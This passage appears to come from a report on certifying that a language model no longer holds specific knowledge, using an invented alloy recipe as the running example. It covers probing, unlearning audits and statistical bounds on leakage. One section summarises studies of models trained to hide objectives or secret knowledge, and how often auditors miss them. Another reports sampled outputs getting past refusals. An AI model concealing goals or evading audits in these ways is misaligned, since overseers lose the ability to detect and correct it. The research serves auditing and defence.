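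None of these studies has a stopping rule that a certifier could adopt. *Deep Ignorance* stopped after two passes through its biology papers, and Sondej and colleagues stopped after ten passes through a much smaller set. Those limits are sensible for an experiment, but an issuer who can choose when to stop can always stop before the network fails, so the rule should be fixed before testing starts. For merrowite, the rule might require the testers to spend the whole $50,000 unless they extract the recipe sooner, and to spend at least half of it on attacks designed after the first ones failed. If the network's lead over the reference model was still growing during the last third of the spending, the issuer would have to pay for more testing or give up the claim.

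## What can inspecting a network's internals show?

Attacks costing $50,000 are an expensive way to discover that a network still contains the merrowite recipe. Anyone who has the weights can also run the network and examine its internal activity. If that activity still carries the recipe, the claim of absence is doubtful even if the network never states the recipe.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read specified information from a network's internal activity. Suppose the metals company wants to know whether its network still connects merrowite with 70 percent copper. Testers take several hundred alloys whose composition is public, give the network a sentence about each, and record the numbers that one layer computes at the last token. They then fit the probe, which in its simplest (linear) form is

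predicted copper content = w · h + b

where h is the recorded activity, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b until the predictions are as close as possible to the true figures, and leaves the network itself unchanged. The testers check the probe on alloys they held back, and repeat the process for other layers. If it works, they apply it to a sentence about merrowite that doesn't mention copper.

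The probe must be fitted without merrowite, because a probe fitted to merrowite alone would learn to output 70 whatever the network contained. A single correct prediction could also be luck, so, as with retraining, an owner with many independent secrets can run a better test. The testers must also know what to look for. Belinkov says in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that probes are mainly useful to people who already have expectations about which properties matter, as a certifier with a knowledge specification does.

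### When a probe's score misleads

A high score does not always mean the probe has found what its makers wanted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings. A flexible probe can find patterns in noise, it can rely on something that merely accompanies the property being tested for, and the network may never use the information the probe reads. The last problem matters less for secrets, since an attacker who has the weights can fit a probe too. Barez and colleagues consider auditing for sensitive information a proper use of probes.

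Shuffled labels help with the first problem. Hewitt and Liang proposed the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers fit a second probe to the same activity but with random labels, and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

In one comparison, probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from a random baseline as from the second layer of a trained language model, and only their selectivity clearly differed. Linear probes were more selective than more complex probes of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear one.

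Shuffling labels must preserve any other pattern that a probe could exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted success or failure from a network's internal state, but success rates varied with the state's position, so a probe could score well by working out the position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat the controls. The merrowite test would have the same problem if every sentence about high-copper alloys came from laboratory reports and the rest came from news articles.

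Selectivity reflects more than the probe's own learning, because the score on random labels also depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. A more direct comparison uses a reference model that never saw the forty reports. If the same procedure also predicts 70 percent copper from that model, the prediction is no evidence that the reports left a trace.

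A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be there in a form the probe can't read. For example, a linear probe can add up numbers but can't detect whether two of them have the same sign. More complex probes can, but they are also better at finding patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues' list of improper uses of probing includes concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent.

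### Measuring what unlearning leaves behind

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to compare networks before and after unlearning. The probes predict a yes-or-no label, Y, which records whether a question belongs to the forget set. Let B be the original network's activity on that question and U the unlearned network's. Then

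information about Y in B = part found only in B + part shared by B and U.

The first part is "unlearned knowledge", which the procedure removed, and the second is "residual knowledge", which survived. To estimate the shared part, the researchers fitted a simple probe to each network's final layer while pushing the two probes to make the same predictions. They measured the result in bits, where a yes-or-no label with even odds contains one bit.

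Researchers tested five unlearning methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the fictitious author profiles in the TOFU benchmark. The table gives the results for the Llama model. Forget quality measures how closely a network's outputs match those of one trained without the data to be forgotten.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
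|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The retrained network is the most important control, because its near-zero score suggests that the probes were not simply detecting the questions' subject matter. Internal and external measures could disagree. On the Gemma model, NPO had better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left three times as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge also predicted how well two known attacks would reverse the unlearning, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a network had trained on given text.

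The figures are less precise than they look. For a given original network, the two parts should add up to the same total whichever unlearning method is used, because the total depends only on B. In the table, they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. An error of that size could change the ranking of similar methods, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.41 and 0.002 bits.

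Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge close to zero could certify unlearning. But they also say that their estimate is a lower bound, so the probes may have missed information even when the value is low. RMU had the lowest estimate here, yet fine-tuning can bring back the knowledge it suppresses. RMU may scramble the activations that a probe reads while leaving much of the knowledge in the weights.

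The audit also measures whether an input belongs to the forget set, not what information the network retains about it, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A network's activity might still be unusual for every question about merrowite after the recipe is gone. To test for the recipe, an owner would need probes for the proportions and the temperature.

### Facts that a network can no longer state

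A network's output probabilities can also carry traces of facts missing from its answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the small model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up correctly answering only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen.

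They also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that sentence. The share of the gain that remained is

(log-probability now − log-probability before learning) ÷ (log-probability just after learning − log-probability before learning).

In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact, yet the median share of the log-probability gain from learning that remained was 69 percent. A model can retain that much and still fail. For example, if learning raised a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10 and 69 percent of that gain remains, the log-probability is now −19.3. The sentence is about a billion times as probable as before learning, but about 11,000 times less probable than just afterward, so other answers can easily be more probable. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained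 material from facts taught later.

The forgetting in this experiment was a side effect of later training. Deliberate unlearning often lowers the probabilities that O'Neill and colleagues measured, so the 69 percent figure may not apply there. They also did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. Still, a certifier could easily adapt the measurement by comparing the probability of "seven parts copper" with those of "six parts" and "eight parts", in both the unlearned network and a reference model. If the unlearned network assigned the true figure the highest probability of the three and the reference model did not, that would be a warning that some knowledge remained, even if the unlearned network never output the figure.

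### Probing a network that never saw the data

Probes can also find useful signals in a network whose developers filtered its training data. Evo 2 is a model trained on genetic sequences, and its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the version with 7 billion weights using BioRiskEval, their tests of what such models can predict about viruses. The model's own outputs had an average correlation of only 0.034 with the measured effects of mutations. A linear probe fitted to its internal activity, without changing the weights, reached 0.159, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such filtering. Another probe predicted how lethal strains of influenza A are in mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46.

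Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter, but their control suggests a more modest conclusion. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 scored 53 percent higher than Llama on mutations and 77 percent higher on lethality, so Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's score on each task, presumably because the probe could rely on simple patterns in the sequences.

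The match with ESM 2 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers trained the mutation probe using 5,600 laboratory measurements on viruses but scored ESM 2 on its raw outputs. A fairer test would fit the same probe to filtered and unfiltered versions of one network, like the matched pairs that Maiwald and colleagues trained for proteins. Evo 2's advantage over Llama may come from general knowledge of genomes that it learned from other organisms. For an owner worried about recovery, though, a capability's strength matters more than its origin. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the mutation predictions far too weak for reliable malicious use.

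### Searching for planted secrets

To find out how often an inspection misses something, researchers have to hide something themselves and let others look for it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this by training a language model to exploit flaws in the way its behavior was rewarded and to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such exercises are hard to repeat because auditors are scarce and can't search again once they know the answer. Later studies have used language models as the auditors.

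In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using different tools. The most effective tools that needed only queries had the tester write the start of a reply and let the model continue. Tools of this type succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the instructions and the user's gender, but did poorly on the secret word.

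Other tools read internal activity. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activity into the words that the network would produce if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activity into many features, which people can often label. Both tools improved the auditor's guesses on ordinary prompts. The same readings from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret, generally gave no benefit, so the signal came from the planted secret. But when the auditor asked for the secret directly, both tools worked less well than the best query methods. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activity may contain no trace of it. An inspector should therefore record activity on prompts that require the knowledge, such as a request to predict how merrowite will behave when heated.

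AuditBench is a larger exercise, with 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests. The auditor was an AI agent that could make ten guesses per investigation. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to complete, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or altered internal activity gave little benefit overall, helping on some models and hurting on others. In one set of runs, a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

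The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. An auditor with the lower rate would clear 78 percent of the models that contain a hidden behavior.

These rates don't apply directly to certification. A certifier already has the merrowite recipe and only needs to check for it, which is easier than an open-ended search. But a planted secret may be easier to find than one learned in ordinary training. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the model's activity toward the secret everywhere, which made the internal tools look unrealistically good.

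An internal audit can therefore reject a network without months of attacks. If a well-controlled probe recovers the secret proportions from the unlearned network but not from the reference model, the company can withdraw its claim. An audit that finds nothing, like an attack that fails, is evidence that the knowledge is absent only to the extent that testers know how often the method finds comparable knowledge when it is present.

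### Networks that keep their facts outside

Inspection would be simpler if a network stored its facts where people could read them. Zhao and colleagues designed limited memory language models to do this in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). These models learn from the start of training to look facts up, whereas ordinary retrieval adds searchable documents to a network that has already memorized a great deal. The developers marked the facts in the training text and put them in a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value. To remove a fact, an administrator deletes its entry. After entries were deleted from a newer version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), a statistical test on the TOFU unlearning benchmark could not distinguish the model from one that had never had the forgotten data.

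Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether deleted facts were gone from the original design. They deleted each fact, including entries that stated it under other names, then asked about it with the database on and then off. In 12,228 comparisons, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time with the database off. With it on, the rate was 0.7 percent for the database released with the model and 13.6 percent for one that Raeesi and Roed filled with related entries. For example, after they deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model could still find it as the seat of the US government.

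The low rate with the database off is encouraging, but the model has only 382 million weights, and even with the database intact it answered fewer than half of the questions exactly. Raeesi and Roed tested only the model's answers, so they would have missed facts that a probe or retraining could bring out. With those tests added, the design might suit the metals company, which could release the network and withhold the merrowite entries. The company would have to choose the design before training, though, and make sure the marking caught every mention of the recipe. Any missed mention would remain in the training text, where the network could memorize it.

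## How much confidence can a number of clean tests give?

Suppose testers ask the merrowite network 3,000 questions about the alloy, and no answer contains the recipe. The network might still disclose it once in every 5,000 answers, because a sample of 3,000 would miss a disclosure that rare more often than not. But the testers can calculate the highest disclosure rate reasonably compatible with their result.

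### The limit after zero disclosures

Let p be the probability that the network discloses the recipe when someone asks it a question drawn at random from some source, such as the queries that customers send. If n tests are independent, the probability that all of them come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that would make such a result only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

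The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. In their example, a cancer drug damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. At 95 percent confidence the limit rises to 35 percent, so seven patients would not be enough to show that the treatment lowers the rate below 31 percent.

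For the merrowite network, 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on the disclosure rate. At that rate, ten million similar queries from customers would produce about 10,000 disclosures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests do not rule out 10,000. Lowering the limit to one expected disclosure in ten million queries would take about 30 million clean tests.

Two testers can also report different limits for the same result if one uses a one-sided interval and the other a two-sided one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 percent chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. With no disclosures in n tests, the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n, so 3,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.12 percent instead of the one-sided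 0.1 percent.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers often test unlearning with greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. The same question then gets the same answer every time, so asking it 3,000 times gives no more evidence than asking it once. Chat products usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that greedy decoding never produces can appear after a few attempts.

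Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore sample many answers to each question and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next one leaks. Their formula also covers tests with some disclosures. It finds the value of p at which that many or fewer would be only 5 percent likely, and reduces to the formula above when there are none. They applied it to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to unlearn the Harry Potter novels. With greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper limit was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

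A test that counts an answer as a leak whenever it contains the right keyword also counts lucky guesses. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) show in *Leak@k* how much guessing can matter. They drew up to 128 answers to each question about the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark and measured how often at least one implied the correct answer.

| Network | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
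| Trained on the authors | 29% | 89% |
| Never trained on the authors to be forgotten | 17% | 62% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 21% | 75% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 11% | 55% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4% |

A reference model that was never trained on the facts still got 62 percent of them right at least once in 128 attempts, so here too its rate is a better standard than zero. RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, finds answers in which a network leaks the facts and trains against them. The resulting network scores far below the reference model because it avoids correct answers that a network without the knowledge would sometimes guess. This supports a claim that the network won't disclose the facts. However, when a question has only a few plausible answers, an attacker might notice which one never appears and infer that it is correct.

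Sampling also exposes models that have the knowledge but refuse to give it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to decline them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Another model graded the answers, and even rare grading errors could inflate that figure. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never complied. People should therefore check the disclosures that software reports before counting them as failures.

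### More than one fact

An agency might have a list of 1,000 secrets and want the disclosure rate for each to be below 0.1 percent. For one secret, 2,995 clean tests are enough at 95 percent confidence. If the agency ran that many tests for each secret, each secret would have a 5 percent risk of passing wrongly. In the worst case, with every rate just above the limit, about 50 of the 1,000 would pass by chance.

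To be 95 percent confident about the whole list, the agency can divide the 5 percent risk equally, which leaves 0.005 percent for each secret. The number of clean tests needed per secret is then

n = log(0.00005) ÷ log(0.999) ≈ 9,900

or 9.9 million in all. The calculation holds even if the secrets are related, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. The number of tests per secret grows slowly as the list gets longer. A thousand secrets require only 3.3 times as many tests each as a single one, and most of the total comes from having to test every secret separately.

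A smaller test would spread 3,000 questions at random over the whole list. If all the answers are clean, the average disclosure rate is below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. But a network that always reveals one secret and never reveals the other 999 has an average rate of 0.1 percent, so it would pass this test about 5 percent of the time.

### An attacker chooses the question

These limits apply only to questions from the same source as the test sample. Suppose one question in 100,000 makes the network recite the merrowite recipe. A random sample of 3,000 questions would miss it 97 percent of the time, and the limit of 0.1 percent would be correct for ordinary customers. But an attacker who finds the question can use it immediately and publish it, and the questions people ask the network would then no longer resemble the sample.

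Even a modest change of wording can matter. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used indirect questions that described a TOFU author instead of giving the name, for instance as a Taiwanese writer known for books on leadership. On these questions, RMU reduced leakage by only 6.7 percent compared with the original model, and a method that filters incoming questions reduced it by 11.2 percent. The paper's own system, which checks each draft answer against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites it if necessary, reduced it by 69.2 percent. Thousands of clean answers to questions that name the author would not have set any upper limit on leakage from the indirect questions.

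Kim and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as

P(answer reveals fact k | question x) ≤ ε for every question x and every fact k.

Certifying that a network lacks specific knowledge is a worst-case claim, because it must hold for every question. Random sampling can support a claim about the average question, but no number of samples can establish that the worst one is safe. The (ε, δ) bound of certified unlearning covers every question, but it limits only how far the model can differ from a reference model.

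The same problem arises for the invented merrowite certificate, where each test is a whole attack. The certificate states that an attacker with $50,000 of computing has at most a 1 in 100 chance of obtaining the recipe. To support this at 95 percent confidence from clean results alone, 299 independent attacks on that budget would all have to fail, which would cost about $15 million in computing. Those attacks would also have to be a random sample of the ones real attackers would make. Nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from, so even 299 failures would not strictly justify the 95 percent figure.

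### Estimating what the sample did not contain

Several research groups try to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the question produces the unwanted output. A question with a probability of one in a million looks the same as one with a probability of zero if a tester only counts disclosures. Jones and colleagues instead calculated how likely the model was to write a specific unwanted sentence, which takes only one pass through the network. They converted each probability into a score,

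score = −log(−log(elicitation probability))

and used a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the scores are high enough. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the worst question in a much larger set.

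In forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all settings, it was too low, which is the dangerous error, in 34 percent of cases. The method assumes that test questions and later questions come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. A certifier could still use it, because they have the true recipe and can calculate the probability of a sentence stating it instead of waiting for the sentence to appear. However, the recipe can be worded in many ways, and a low probability for one wording is little evidence that the others are also improbable.

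Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using an altered copy of the network. They adjust its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by

probability under the original network ÷ probability under the altered copy.

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original network gives harmful answers. The method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful ones 95 percent of the time. The method requires access to the network's internal activity, and it works only if the altered copy discloses things in the same ways as the original. The estimates also changed by orders of magnitude when the researchers reworded a request without trying to evade the model's safeguards.

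A third approach estimates the probability of rare events in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. If one answer in ten passes a first threshold of length, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. The software concentrates its search near the prompts that passed the previous stage, so it can estimate such a probability with as few as 200 queries. The researchers define the probability over prompts generated from random numbers by a fixed mathematical rule. They warn that the results do not estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually, such as the number of parts of the merrowite recipe that an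 answer gets right. A network that gives either the whole recipe or nothing would offer no intermediate stages.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit on the probability that a model continues a prompt harmfully. Their program follows the continuations that seem most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The limit is proven, because any harmful continuations the program missed could only raise the total. In one test of Microsoft's Phi-4, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful and put the probability between zero and about 26 percent. With the same budget, the search proved under most settings that the probability was above zero, though in one case the proven limit was only about 4 in 10^34. A probability that small has no practical importance, but it is a good reason for a certificate not to say that a model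 will never produce a harmful text. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any text some tiny probability, including a recipe that was not in its training data.

### A guarantee from calibration

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee about a system's answers rather than an estimate. One language model drafts an answer, and a second scores how well it avoids the forbidden subject. If the score is too low, the first model tries again using the second model's comments. The researchers run this loop on a set of calibration questions and record how many rounds each one needs. They then set the maximum number of rounds high enough for about 90 percent of those questions. For new questions from the same source, the system will produce an acceptable answer within that maximum at least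 90 percent of the time. This technique, conformal prediction, requires no assumptions about how the model works.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so a particular run can fall short. Across seven sets of questions and two sizes of Google's Gemma model, the measured rate ranged from 80.7 to 96.4 percent and was below 90 percent in half of the 14 combinations. Verifier errors can also weaken the guarantee. If the verifier misjudges a share ε of the answers, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε, where α is the failure rate the designers chose to allow. With α at 10 percent and ε at 5 percent, the guarantee is 85 percent.

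Allowing one unacceptable answer in ten is far too lenient for a weapons secret. Tightening α to 0.1 percent would require at least 999 calibration questions, which is easy to arrange, and a verifier with an error rate well below 0.1 percent, which is much harder. Even then, the method would leave the weights unchanged. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no protection against someone with direct access to the weights, so it could support only a disclosure claim.

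### When the test itself can miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a trial reports no side effects, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. The 3/n rule accounts only for the number of patients and assumes that the researchers would have noticed any side effect that occurred.

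For a neural network, the corresponding measure of thoroughness is sensitivity, the probability that a test finds the knowledge when it is present. Testers can estimate it with positive controls, harmless facts that they plant in a network and then try to extract. Suppose they plant 30 invented alloy recipes and the test finds all 30. The lower limit on sensitivity, s, comes from the same reasoning as before:

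s^30 = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.90.

A perfect score on 30 controls shows only that the test finds at least about 90 percent of facts like these. With one miss, the lower limit would be 85 percent. Showing that the test finds at least 99 percent would take 299 controls without a miss. Carter and Woolson repeat an earlier statistician's warning that a small study with no missed cases can create unreasonable optimism about a diagnostic test.

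What a clean result means also depends on how likely the knowledge was to be there in the first place. If the test never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(present after a clean test) = P(present) × (1 − s) ÷ [P(present) × (1 − s) + P(absent)]

where the probabilities on the right are those before the test. The table shows the result for three starting points.

| Probability before the test | After, if s = 50% | After, if s = 90% | After, if s = 99% |
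|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 16% |

A starting probability of 95 percent that the recipe is present is reasonable for a network that trained on all forty merrowite reports and then went through an unlearning method that retraining usually reverses. After a clean test with 90 percent sensitivity, the recipe is still more likely present than absent. If the developer had filtered out the reports before training, the starting probability might be 5 percent, and the same clean test would reduce it to about half a percent. A test would need a sensitivity of about 99.7 percent for a clean result to lower the first network's probability from 95 to 5 percent. Demonstrating that sensitivity would require the test to detect more than 1,000 positive controls without missing any.

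### Adding more tests

Combining tests raises sensitivity, but by less when the tests miss facts for the same reason, as they often do. Two probes that read the same layer, for example, will both fail if the recipe is stored in a form that appears only in later layers. Suppose each test misses 10 percent of hidden facts and the starting probability that the model has the knowledge is 95 percent. If the misses are independent, together the tests miss only 1 percent, and two clean results lower the probability to 16 percent. If the second test finds only half of what the first missed, together they miss 5 percent, and the probability falls only to 49 percent. If the second test finds none of it, the probability stays at 66 percent, the same as after one clean result.

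Related questions cause the same problem for the 3/n rule. Testers might produce 3,000 questions by writing 100 and having software reword each one 30 times. If all 30 versions of a question always give the same result, the testers have only 100 independent results, and the upper limit is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Evaluators can measure the sensitivity of a whole set of tests by running all of them on the same positive controls and counting how many controls at least one test finds. This avoids assuming that the tests' misses are independent.

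### Are planted facts like real ones?

The 90 percent limit applies to the real secret only if the controls are as hard to find as it is. They may well be easier, because testers usually plant a fact by fine-tuning a finished network on many short statements of it, while the network may have learned the real one from a few passing mentions in long documents. In the hidden-behavior audits described earlier, the success rate more than halved between the easiest and hardest ways of planting and concealing a behavior, so a sensitivity measured on the easy group would have been far too high for the hard one. Testers can reduce the difference by putting the controls into the original training data, in documents of the same kind and number as those containing the secret.

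Unlearning also makes a test's sensitivity harder to measure. If the planted facts used as controls have not gone through the unlearning procedure, they are still intact, so they show only how well the test finds knowledge that nobody has tried to remove. If they have gone through it, they may really be gone, and when the test fails to find one, nobody can tell whether the test missed it or there was nothing to find. One partial answer is to check the controls with a stronger method, such as the retraining test on held-back facts, and count only the ones it recovers. This leaves out any fact that the stronger method also misses, so the measured sensitivity would still tend to be too high.

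### Which numbers could a certificate carry?

A disclosure certificate could accurately state that the network disclosed nothing in 3,000 answers to questions drawn from a named source, and that its disclosure rate on similar questions is below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. It should give the decoding settings, because greedy decoding and random sampling can produce very different results. It should also state whether the limit applies to each fact or to the average across facts, and give the reference model's rate on the same questions.

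The certificate also has to account for earlier attempts. A network with a true disclosure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a developer tests 20 slightly different versions, each with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reporting only the version that passed would make the 95 percent confidence meaningless. The developer could avoid this by freezing the final weights, then testing them once on questions it had never used.

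For a recovery claim, the issuer can report how many attacks failed, what resources each one used, and how many positive controls the same attacks found. The issuer can report the lower limit on sensitivity alongside that last count if the certificate explains how the testers planted the controls. There is no comparable basis for a percentage chance that a future attacker will succeed, so the merrowite certificate would have to label its 1 in 100 as expert judgment.

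Most readers want to know the probability that the knowledge is gone, but the tests alone cannot establish it. It also depends on the probability assigned before testing, about which a developer and a skeptical buyer may reasonably disagree. The issuer could print the calculation for several starting probabilities, as in the table above, and let readers apply their own.

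## How do other fields certify that something is absent?

Manufacturers of sterile syringes, countries that export livestock, nuclear inspectors and organizations that discard old disks all have to vouch for an absence they cannot observe directly, and none of them relies only on repeated tests that find nothing.

### Sterile medical products

A manufacturer that labels a syringe sterile is claiming that the syringe is very unlikely to carry a living microbe. The usual limit, called the sterility assurance level, is one chance in a million per item.

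Testing finished syringes could not establish this. If 1 percent of a batch is contaminated, which is ten thousand times the limit, the chance that a sample of 20 includes a contaminated syringe is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

so the test would miss the problem 82 percent of the time. By the 3/n rule, supporting the one-in-a-million limit at 95 percent confidence would take about three million clean syringes, and testing a syringe for microbes makes it unusable.

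Manufacturers therefore validate the process instead. At a given temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving microbes every minute. Suppose each syringe starts with 1,000 microbes and the sterilizer kills 90 percent of the survivors per minute. After three minutes, an average of one microbe per syringe is left, and after nine minutes, one per million syringes. Engineers can't observe the last figure directly, so they measure the kill rate while there are still enough survivors to count, then extrapolate. They also put strips carrying a known number of unusually heat-resistant spores where the sterilizer is hardest to heat, run the cycle and try to grow whatever is left. After that, they record the temperature and time for every batch.

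The spores on the strips are positive controls, chosen to be harder to kill than the microbes normally found on a syringe, so any error tends to be on the safe side. Using planted facts as controls in a network may lead to errors in the unsafe direction, because in Deeb and Roger's experiments, facts added by fine-tuning seemed easier to remove for good than facts from general training.

The same extrapolation does not work for unlearning. Researchers know of no law by which each further step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining knowledge, so a developer cannot run a method for longer and calculate what is left. Retraining also often brings back knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, whereas a dead spore stays dead. Certified unlearning gives a calculated bound, but only on the influence of specified training data and so far only for small networks.

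Filtering the training data is closer to sterilization because a developer can measure how well a filter works, for example by adding marked, harmless documents to the raw text and counting how many get through. But the filter would have to be extremely good. If its errors were independent, a filter with a 99 percent chance of catching each merrowite report would have only a 67 percent chance of catching all forty.

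### Freedom from animal disease

Countries that export animals often have to convince trading partners that they are free of a disease. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body, publishes rules for such claims. WOAH's *Aquatic Animal Disease Surveillance* (2024) accepts four kinds of evidence. A country can show that it has no species able to catch the disease, that a working reporting system has found no cases for years, that targeted surveys have found none, or that surveys after an outbreak show the disease is gone.

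Survey designers begin by choosing a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the survey should be able to detect. WOAH's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), the equivalent chapter for land animals, defines confidence as the probability that surveillance would detect the infection if the population had it. Authorities must specify the sensitivity of each test and document how they estimated it. For a random sample of n animals from a large population, if no test gives a false alarm,

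confidence = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)^n.

With a design prevalence of 2 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, 165 animals with negative results give 95 percent confidence. Lowering the design prevalence to 0.2 percent raises the number to 1,663. Designers also have to allow for the tendency of infected animals to cluster on particular farms.

A clean survey therefore supports only the claim that the disease, if present, is rarer than the design prevalence. Because infections spread, waiting before the survey makes a clean result stronger evidence of absence. For aquatic diseases, WOAH normally requires a year of precautions against new introductions before the surveys start, which gives any existing infection time to reach a detectable level.

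Knowledge does not spread through a finished network in this way. If one question in 100,000 produces the merrowite recipe today, the proportion will be the same next year.

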